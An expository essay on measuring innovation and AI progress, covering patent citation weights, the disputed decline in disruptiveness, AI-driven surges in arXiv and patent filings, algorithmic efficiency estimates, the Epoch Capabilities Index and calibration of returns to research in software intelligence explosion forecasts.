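The oldest way to weight patents by importance is to count how often later patents cite each one. *A Penny for Your Quotes* (Trajtenberg, 1990) tested this on medical CT scanners. Simple patent counts were correlated with manufacturers' research spending, while citation-weighted counts were correlated with how much the improvements were worth to users. *Market Value and Patent Citations* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2005) found that one extra citation per patent was associated with a 3 percent higher market value for the firm. However, citations take years to accumulate, and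 later patents may cite more because their applicants and examiners search more thoroughly.

Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and co-authors used stock prices instead in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017). They measured how a company's share price moved relative to the market in the days after it received a patent, and estimated how much of the movement was due to the patent. Investors had already expected most applications to succeed, so this movement reflects only part of the patent's value. Kogan and co-authors put the average chance of success at 56 percent, so if the patent added $10 million to the company's market value in those days, they would divide that by 0.44 and value the patent at about $23 million.

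The resulting values predicted which firms would grow, and an index built from them was related to later growth in output and TFP. But the method covers only listed companies and measures a patent's private value, meaning its value to its owner. Kogan and co-authors found that firms tended to shrink when their competitors innovated, so some of that value is a loss to competitors.

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), by Bryan Kelly and co-authors, compares the wording of patents. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, as would happen if it introduced an idea that others took up. The method works back to 1840, long before patents systematically included citations. The number of breakthroughs, defined as the highest-scoring patents, rose in the 1880s with electricity and transport, in the 1920s and 1930s with chemicals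 and electricity, and after 1980 with computers and communications.

These weights are much better for ranking patents from the same period than for comparing different periods. Kelly and co-authors subtract each year's average score because language and the quality of scanned text change over time. The correction is sensible, but it also removes any real change in how much the average patent contributes, and estimating β requires measuring that change.

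### The dispute over disruptiveness

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk asked whether the typical discovery now changes its field less than it once did. They used the CD index, which starts from the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. The index divides later works into three groups:

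CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 4, the index is 0.33. The index ranges from −1 to 1, and a paper that completely displaces its sources scores 1.

Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. For patents, it fell by 79 to 92 percent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew.

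The main reply, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and co-authors, 2024), concerns works for which the database lists no references. B and R are zero for these works, so any that are later cited get the maximum score of 1. Many of them do have references that are missing from the database, and this is more common for older works. Suppose 10 percent of early papers and 1 percent of recent ones have this defect, and all other papers score 0.02. The average then falls from 0.118 to 0.030, a decline of 75 percent, although correctly recorded papers are as disruptive as before. When Holst and co-authors removed the defective records, most of the decline disappeared.

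Jeffrey Macher and co-authors found a related error in the patent data. The data left out citations to patents issued before 1976, which made early patents look more original than they were. Other critics point out that reference lists have grown longer, which by itself lowers the index. Park, Leahey and Funk answer that a decline remains after they adjust for works without references. The original percentages are probably much too large, but researchers haven't settled whether there was a smaller, real decline.

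Even a firmly established decline in the index would be hard to use in a takeoff model, because the index measures whether later work cites a discovery instead of its predecessors. A discovery can greatly improve a technology while later work still cites those predecessors.

Clancy reviews other attempts to count important discoveries, most of which suggest a slowdown. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of science Nobel Prizes went to work published in the preceding 20 years, compared with about half today. The number of celebrated scientists per person rose until about 1950 and then fell, though historians may not yet have recognised recent ones. Staša Milojević counts distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles and finds that the number rose for most of the twentieth century but has fallen since 2005. None of these measures gives a growth rate for technology, so they can't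 supply a value of r.

### Law, fees and strategy

The number of patents can change a great deal even when technology does not. Griliches showed that grants depended partly on how many examiners the US patent office employed. Grants dropped sharply in 1979 because the office had no budget to print the patents it had approved.

The United States created a specialised patent appeals court in 1982, which made patents easier to defend. In *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found that semiconductor firms roughly doubled their patents per dollar of research over the following decade. Chipmakers told the researchers they were building up portfolios to negotiate with rivals, who could otherwise block a billion-dollar factory. Counting patents would therefore give a doubling of research productivity in chips over a period when productivity measured by transistor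 counts was falling almost 7 percent a year, or by half in a decade.

Similar changes continue today. *National offices report increases in national patent applications throughout Europe*, an overview by the law firm EIP, partly links the rise in Italy to a 2023 reform that gave universities ownership of their academics' inventions. Sweden's patent office points to a European fund that helps small companies pay for protection. In India, applications rose 37.5 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), far faster than Indian technology can have improved.

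A gradual change in patenting habits distorts estimates of r more than a sudden one, because it looks like ordinary growth. Suppose the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year and their stock of inventions grows 2 percent, so r is 0.5. If companies file 2 percent more patents per invention each year, the patent stock eventually grows about 4 percent a year and r appears to be 1.

### What AI does to the counts

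AI makes papers and patent applications easier to write, whether or not it makes discoveries easier. The clearest data come from arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers released before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Annual growth rose from about 10 percent in the first period to about 40 percent in the second, which cut the doubling time from about seven and a half years to about two. A forecaster watching for explosive growth would look for this kind of acceleration.

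Some of the increase is probably real research, since AI also speeds up programming and data analysis. But Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and describes researchers who split one study into several papers. The biologist Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with at most three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap, because AI has removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can write. Avasthi objects that the volume of science on the server will now depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. The cap also makes the number of arXiv papers a weaker measure of progress, because if it holds submissions down, the count would level off even during a real surge in discoveries.

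The cap has not yet had that effect. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions reached a record 42,152 in October. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not every co-author, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

The clearest signs of AI in patent offices are among people who file without a lawyer. In Australia, they filed 82 percent more standard applications in the first ten months of 2025 than the average for the previous five years, and Patentology (2025), a blog on Australian patents, can find no plausible cause except generative AI. These applicants still filed only 2.6 percent of the total, so the increase added little more than 1 percent to the national count. EIP notes that the number of applicants without representatives doubled in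 Sweden in 2025, and that Norway's patent office receives many applications that AI appears to have drafted.

About 9 percent of patent filings on generative AI itself in 2025 belonged to families covering two or more jurisdictions, according to Foley's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), a law firm's summary of WIPO data. The low share could mean that applicants don't think their inventions are worth the cost of protecting abroad. Foley gives two other reasons: Chinese applicants usually file at home, and many portfolios are too new for their owners to have extended them abroad.

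The law also determines which AI discoveries enter the count. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires examiners to reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention. Inventions that AI systems worked out and no person had conceived in this sense would not qualify for US patents. If people could claim such inventions, the statistics would record an increase in human inventiveness, because the office has no separate standard for AI-assisted inventions and normally presumes that the named inventors are the real ones.

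### Papers, patents and the inputs to AI research

Some researchers have used counts to measure progress in AI itself. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared AI papers, AI patents and benchmark results with the computing power and people available to produce them. Their model is:

Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

Y is the measure of output, K is the stock of computing capacity in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is a residual. The exponents come from national accounts, where pay makes up about 80 percent of value added in the research industry.

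Computing capacity doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled only about every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk attribute this difference to the exponent of 0.2 on computing capacity (K), which means that K must double five times for output (Y) to double once. This explains the ten-year doubling only if the number of researchers (L) stayed constant. If L also grew 3 percent a year, output would double in about seven and a half years.

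Douglas and Verstyuk chose the exponents before looking at the output data, so the model could have failed. This makes their work closer to a test than most work on takeoff. The model fits counts of papers and patents fairly well over five decades. Benchmark measures, however, doubled every two and a half to three years, as did AI patents after 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has taken a growing share of all computing. Allowing for this improves the fit for the other measures but not for papers.

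With the same research inputs, a steady-growth estimate of r would be three to four times as high for benchmarks as for papers. The model can't provide an r because it has no β. It also compares papers per year, which are a flow, with the level of benchmark performance. A flow and the corresponding level grow at the same rate when growth is steady, but their growth rates diverge when growth speeds up, as it would in an explosion.

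### Using counts in an explosion forecast

Nobody knows by what percentage research input rises when the number of patents or papers rises by one percent, so there is no threshold to compare r with. The counts would also miss much of the progress that would drive a software intelligence explosion, because AI companies keep many of their training methods secret. Patent counts omit the open-source code changes that made the Stockfish chess program far more efficient.

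Counts are also too closely tied to research effort. Griliches reported that differences in research spending explain most of the differences in patenting between firms. Clancy notes that the number of papers per author barely changed during the twentieth century, so the number of papers grew about as fast as the number of authors. A steady-growth estimate based on paper counts would give an r close to 1, regardless of what the papers contained.

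The greatest strength of patents is that they record who did the research. Each patent lists its inventors, its technical field and usually the company that owns it, so economists can match patents to research budgets more precisely than they can match TFP. Bloom and colleagues used patents this way to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors.

Patents carry exact filing dates, but offices usually publish applications only after 18 months. In November 2026, WIPO's latest breakdown by field was for 2024. Measures based on citations or text comparisons need several more years. Stock prices react within days of a patent being granted, but companies usually wait years for the grant. Preprints also appear within days, but arXiv's figures from 2024 to 2026 would have given a false alarm to anyone who treated them as a direct measure of scientific progress.

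## Compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability indexes

AI has a unit of progress that most fields lack, the arithmetic operation. Every operation counts the same, whereas one patent can contain far more progress than another. Training a leading language model takes on the order of 10^26 operations, and a developer who reaches the same performance with half as many has doubled algorithmic efficiency.

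Effective compute is only useful as a unit if forecasters separate the amount of computing from how well developers use it. Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times as many operations as last year's, and better methods make each operation worth three of last year's. Physical compute has then grown fourfold, algorithmic efficiency threefold and effective compute twelvefold.

### Physical compute is an input

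Physical compute is a form of capital, and companies get more of it by buying chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending at the leading companies has grown faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. When the price of an operation falls, the number of operations grows faster than spending.

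Much of this compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The best-known public series tracks the compute used in the largest training runs, so it is a poor measure of total research input.

A software intelligence explosion would not appear in physical compute, because by definition it happens with a fixed stock of chips. It would appear in effective compute, but that series also rises when a company buys more chips. The right measure of technology for a software forecast is therefore algorithmic efficiency, and using effective compute instead inflates r, the returns to research. If research input grows fourfold a year in the example above, r is ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79, when A stands for algorithmic efficiency, and ln 12/ln 4, or 1.79, when A stands for effective compute.

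"Effective compute" also has two meanings. Most researchers apply it to training, where it determines how capable a model is. Tadepalli applies it to running trained models, where it is the amount of research work the available chips can do, measured in equivalent human researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and running efficiency as separate stocks, because one can improve without the other. A company can also raise one by lowering the other, without any new ideas. If it trains a smaller model on much more text, training takes more compute to reach the same score, but each answer takes less.

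### Efficiency as what compute leaves unexplained

The most direct way to measure efficiency is to repeat an old result with new methods. Cunningham and colleagues note that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5x a year.

Reproducing a recent result with old methods would be far too expensive, so researchers infer the algorithmic efficiency of leading models from how much better those models have become. The inference takes three steps, illustrated here with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

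1. They estimate how much the score rises with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold (e-fold) increase, or 4.5 points per doubling.

2. They convert the improvement into effective compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of February 2025. Dividing 16 by 6.5 gives 2.46, and e^2.46 is 11.7, so the newer model has nearly twelve times the effective compute.

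3. They divide by the growth in physical compute. Anthropic has not published it for these two models, but if it was fourfold, algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 2.9.

In growth rates, the calculation is:

g_A = g_E − g_T

Here g_E is the growth rate of effective compute and g_T is that of training compute. A is a residual like TFP, a comparison Cunningham and colleagues also make. As with TFP, every error in the other terms ends up in the residual. If training compute only doubled between the two Claude models, for example, efficiency rose 5.9-fold instead of 2.9-fold.

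The slope matters as much as the growth in compute. If compute alone adds 5 points per e-fold instead of 6.5, the 16 points represent a 25-fold rise in effective compute, and with fourfold growth in physical compute the efficiency gain is 6.1-fold. The slope is easy to overestimate because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute. A line fitted through models from different years will tend to attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute, which makes the residual too small.

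The residual also contains things that few people would call algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of that progress comes from filtering, which is software, but some comes from training material that companies pay experts to write. If nobody counts those purchases as an input, their effect appears in A, much as the effect of unrecorded investment appears in TFP.

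Some software progress gets counted as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that keeping ever faster and more numerous chips busy takes constant engineering. Suppose a company's new chips have ten times the peak speed of its old ones. Without new software the company would get only 10 percent of that peak, but its engineers get 40 percent, the same share as with the old chips. The accounts would show a tenfold increase in compute and no algorithmic progress, although without the engineers' work the increase would have been only 2.5-fold.

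### Estimates from 1.5x to 10x a year

Published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The standard historical figure is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and co-authors. The paper fits an equation to results from more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating the accuracy of a model's predictions to its size, training data and date. It estimates that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew 2.8x a year. The 95 percent range is five to fourteen months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year.

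This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful work, and they have found better ways of using models after training. Estimates for AI software as a whole are therefore higher. Cunningham and colleagues list two, 3.5x a year from Parker Whitfill and co-authors in 2025 and 10x a year from Ho in February 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed score on the index falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

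*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, covers running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. They then restricted the data to open models, whose prices reflect costs more closely because any company can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. About 3x a year remained, so this estimate is also a residual.

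*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also re-examined pretraining and found that efficiency grew about 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x a year for frontier models.

| Estimate | What falls | Efficiency growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-authors, small models | Pretraining compute for a given accuracy | 1.5x | 21 months |
| Gundlach and co-authors, frontier models | Pretraining compute for a given accuracy | 2.5x | 9 months |
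| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given accuracy | 3x | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Compute to run a model at a given score | 3x | 8 months |
| Whitfill and co-authors | Compute for a given capability, all software | 3.5x | 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given index score | 6x | 5 months |
| Ho, 2026 | Compute for a given capability, all software | 10x | 4 months |

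A steady-growth estimate of r is proportional to the logarithm of these figures, so 10x gives an estimate 2.1 times as high as 3x does and 5.7 times as high as 1.5x does. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would reduce the uncertainty about a software explosion more than knowing all the other inputs to his model combined.

### Improvements that only work at scale

The gap between small and frontier models matters for more than measurement. According to the 2024 estimate, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and co-authors trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and other published methods covered in a survey added less than another tenfold.

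Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At small scale it is only moderately better than the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, but its advantage grows with compute. Over eleven years, a gain of 1.5x a year compounds to about 90-fold, and 2.5x a year to about 24,000-fold. Researchers who train small models have therefore seen much less progress than those who train large ones.

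The standard calculation assumes C = A·T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A improves every training run by the same factor. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T)·T

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until compute grows. The table shows a developer whose algorithmic efficiency and compute both grow fourfold in the first year. The stock of chips then stays fixed for two years, while researchers keep improving the algorithms.

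| Year | Algorithms, A | Compute, T | Capability, C | Measured efficiency, C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 160,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 400 | 160,000 | 400 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 40,960,000 | 6,400 |

An analyst who calculated efficiency as C/T in the first year would find that it grew 4x and might expect that growth to continue with the same chips, but capability doesn't rise in years 2 and 3. In year 4 the developer gets sixteen times the compute, and measured efficiency rises sixteenfold although nobody invents anything that year. In this model, a software explosion can't push C beyond T², whatever value of r the analyst estimated.

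Real algorithms are less extreme, and there are two good replies to the worry. One, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have produced algorithms for large scales because they knew that compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of the same chips, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do. The GPT-2 record offers some support for this. People have worked hard to train small models of this kind quickly, including in a public contest, and the gain of about 2.5x a year is well above the 1.5x that Gundlach and co-authors found for small models. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one figure measures training time rather than operations.

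In the other reply, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence biases r upwards but argues that the size of the bias depends on how a company does the calculation. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of a model for each word, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An analyst who credits the technique with the larger gain, which it delivers only after years of growth in compute, gets a badly inflated figure.

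Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with the one before. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3x. For a forecast with fixed chips, it should instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5×10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. The correction lowers r by 24 percent, which could matter close to a threshold but wouldn't overturn a high estimate.

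His argument applies to figures that companies calculate privately from year to year. Outsiders mostly have to use other evidence. The 2024 estimate covers a decade in which training compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and the main innovation of that decade is most useful at large scale.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires a fixed level of performance, but a benchmark that no model could pass in 2023 may be too easy to separate the models of 2026. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference note on the method, lists the ability to score a model from any subset of the benchmarks as its main advantage.

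The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Suppose s is 0.1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. If a model scores 88 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one, their difficulties are 20 points apart. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, the hard one has a difficulty of 150. A later model that takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 percent has a capability of 160, and the formula predicts a score of 95 percent on the easy one. In practice, a computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

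The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 1,000 points to every model and every benchmark would not change its predictions. The index therefore has no natural zero. The size of a point is also a convention, because doubling all the points and halving every s would leave the predictions the same. Epoch AI fixed the zero and the size of a point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

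ECI points are therefore like degrees Celsius or Elo points in chess. It makes sense to say that one model's lead over a second is twice its lead over a third, or that the best score now rises twice as many points a year as it used to, but a percentage of a score is meaningless.

For that reason, the raw index can't serve as A in the idea production function. Cunningham and colleagues instead use e^ECI, so each additional point raises A by the same percentage. The choice of e as the base is arbitrary, and they note that it affects the slope of 6.5 but not the loop gain.

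Even equal intervals depend on the assumption that scores follow this particular S-shaped curve. The top of the scale is especially unreliable. A model that answered every question correctly would fit any sufficiently high value of C, so its index would be infinite unless the statisticians imposed a limit. This is another coordinate singularity. Errors in the answer keys instead make capability appear to level off, because scores stop near 95 percent if 5 percent of the official answers are wrong.

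Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to make its own version of the index, adding many private benchmarks. The reference note *Epoch AI* warns that scores from the two indexes are not directly comparable because the versions share too few tests.

The index can show a change of pace but not its cause. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun that year, observes that the best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But while the scores of OpenAI's models began rising faster in 2024, those of Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025, by a similar factor.

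Many people attribute the later change to AI coding agents helping with AI research, which would be a sign of the software feedback loop. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. Either explanation fits a single doubling of the slope, but a feedback loop should keep raising the slope, whereas a new training method would raise it once.

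### Pretraining loss and reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss has become another candidate measure because two companies published their data. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of five means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using them to set limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

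*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

The loss on this test probably doesn't track effective compute so simply that the result can be read as a sevenfold acceleration in software. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more material of that kind could lower it without making the model much better at anything else. If each doubling of effective compute lowered the loss by a fixed amount, and effective compute in pretraining grew only threefold a year before 2026, growth seven times as fast would be 3^7, or more than 2,000-fold a year. Nothing else suggests a gain of that size. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*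 reports that measures of capability did not accelerate to the same extent.

Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Radar Digital adds that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

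If Anthropic's index has the same slope as Epoch AI's, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a 30-fold increase in effective training compute. An efficiency series based on loss would show almost none of this increase. However, not all of the gain came from better software, because reinforcement learning takes additional compute and reasoning models perform many more operations per answer. A company with a fixed stock of chips can therefore run fewer copies of a reasoning model at once, which partly offsets the benefit to its research.

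Loss values from different companies can't be compared directly. Kaplan cautions that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

### Kaplan on algorithms and training compute

Kaplan's article contains the most important recent evidence on how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. He writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world in some respect. Public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

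Ho and co-authors concluded that growing compute contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement of language models up to 2023. One measure of the balance is algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute, ln A/(ln A + ln T), where A and T are the annual growth factors of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute 4x, the share is 44 percent. It is 62 percent with 10x and 4x, and 77 percent with 10x and 2x. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum essay, guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of progress, which would fit the higher estimates of efficiency growth much better than the lower ones.

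Public estimates of training compute went wrong because companies keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had to infer them from incomplete clues. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, explains what he now thinks was wrong with his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models. He had inferred the models' size from Anthropic's prices and probable profit margin, assuming that its chips run efficiently. If they run less efficiently, the same price pays for a smaller model. He had also assumed that Anthropic trained the models on more text for their size than he now thinks, and in a number format that lets chips perform more operations per second.

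The errors multiply because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Nesov's old figures of 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter give 3×10^26 operations. His new guesses of 450 billion and 60 give 7×10^25, about a quarter as much and below Anthropic's limit. These are still guesses, but they show how several individually reasonable assumptions can together produce a fourfold error.

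Outsiders may also have inferred Anthropic's compute from the capability of its models. An analyst who assumes ordinary training methods will conclude that a very capable model took a lot of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

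As with errors in research input, an overestimate of compute distorts growth rates only if its size changes over time. If outsiders estimated compute correctly for 2024 models but four times too high for 2026 models, they overstated its growth by a factor of two a year. Efficiency growth that they estimated at 3x a year would then have been 6x.

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show whether this happened, because it gives only an upper limit on compute for most of one year's models, and calculating a growth rate requires figures for particular models in at least two years. Nesov also notes that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure is a strong reason to distrust low estimates of efficiency growth that rely on outside guesses about recent compute, but it doesn't provide enough information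 to calculate a replacement.

### Which of these measures can stand for A

For the software loop, efficiency in running models is most clearly linked to research input, because it determines the supply of automated research labour. Of the estimates above, only the 3x from *The Price of Progress* measures this kind of efficiency, and only at scores that models had already reached. A tenfold drop in the cost of running a model as good as the best of 2024 is of limited use if the research requires the best model of 2026.

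Training efficiency is less directly linked to research output, because it makes models more capable and a forecaster still has to know how much more research a more capable model does. The same information is missing for the ECI, and this matters more than the index's arbitrary units. None of these series has a known link to GDP, so forecasters can't use them to calibrate a model of the whole economy without further assumptions about how businesses use AI.

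An error about compute can distort both the efficiency estimate, A, and the research input, I. Compute is subtracted to obtain A, and it is also part of I because researchers need it for experiments. Suppose effective compute grows 12x a year, and a forecaster believes that all kinds of compute grow 4x when they really grow 2x. Efficiency growth then appears to be 3x instead of 6x. If research input grows in line with compute, the forecaster calculates an r of ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79, which is below the usual threshold, when the true value is ln 6/ln 2, or 2.6, which is above it.

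The data on research input are poor but improving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among uses. Regular snapshots would be valuable because the division can change very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

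These measures can show much shorter-term changes than TFP or patents. Companies release new models every few weeks, and their scores are usually available within days. A year-long acceleration would therefore give dozens of readings on a capability index, though far fewer on training compute. But the readings are noisy. Radar Digital gives METR's range for the acceleration in OpenAI's loss as four to ten times.

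The main weakness of these measures is that they may become unreliable as AI development changes. Pretraining loss was a good guide to capability until reinforcement learning became important, and efficiency estimates from years of rapidly growing compute may not hold when compute is fixed. If AI systems do the research, they may find improvements fastest where a benchmark gives them a clear target, which would raise the index more than their ability to do research. Companies could test now whether efficiency gains depend on scale by training each year's algorithms with the previous year's compute, as Davidson suggests, and publish the result. This would measure progress at fixed compute, the condition assumed for a software explosion, and would cost no more than the previous year's training run.

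## Calibrating models of a software-only explosion

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the forecast depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above or below one. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli puts the growth of research input at 0.86 log points a year, a factor of e^0.86, or 2.36. The figure averages two estimates of how fast AI companies add staff, 0.85 for OpenAI and about 0.88 for AI laboratories in general.

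Published estimates of efficiency growth run from 1.5x to 10x a year. For 3x, r is ln 3/0.86, or 1.28. The table adds the two extremes and shows what each r would mean if AI had taken over all the research, efficiency first doubled in one month, and λ were one. Each later doubling would then take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Efficiency growth per year | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Singularity in the equation |
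|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.47 | 118% longer | never |
| 3x | 1.28 | 14% shorter | after 7 months |
| 10x | 2.68 | 35% shorter | after 3 months |

The break-even rate is 2.36x a year, or a doubling about every ten months. With all other assumptions the same, a forecaster should expect progress to fade under the lowest estimate of efficiency growth and to explode under the highest.

The growth of research input is also uncertain. Company headcounts include people who do no research. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow only about 23 percent a year, or 0.21 log points. With that input, efficiency growth of 3x gives an r of 5.3. Whether to use company or sector-wide staff growth depends on how many of the ideas behind leading models come from the leading companies.

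### Published estimates of r for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's analysis for Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Their example is an AI system that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is 1.7 and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. If every doubling takes three times as many, r is 0.63 and the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half.

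Eth and Davidson rely most on evidence from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). They raise this by up to a factor of two for improvements made after pretraining, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't reflect, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because a growing supply of chips contributed to past progress. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large compared with the gap between 1.4 and the threshold of 1. Halving 1.4, for instance, would put it below the threshold, at 0.7.

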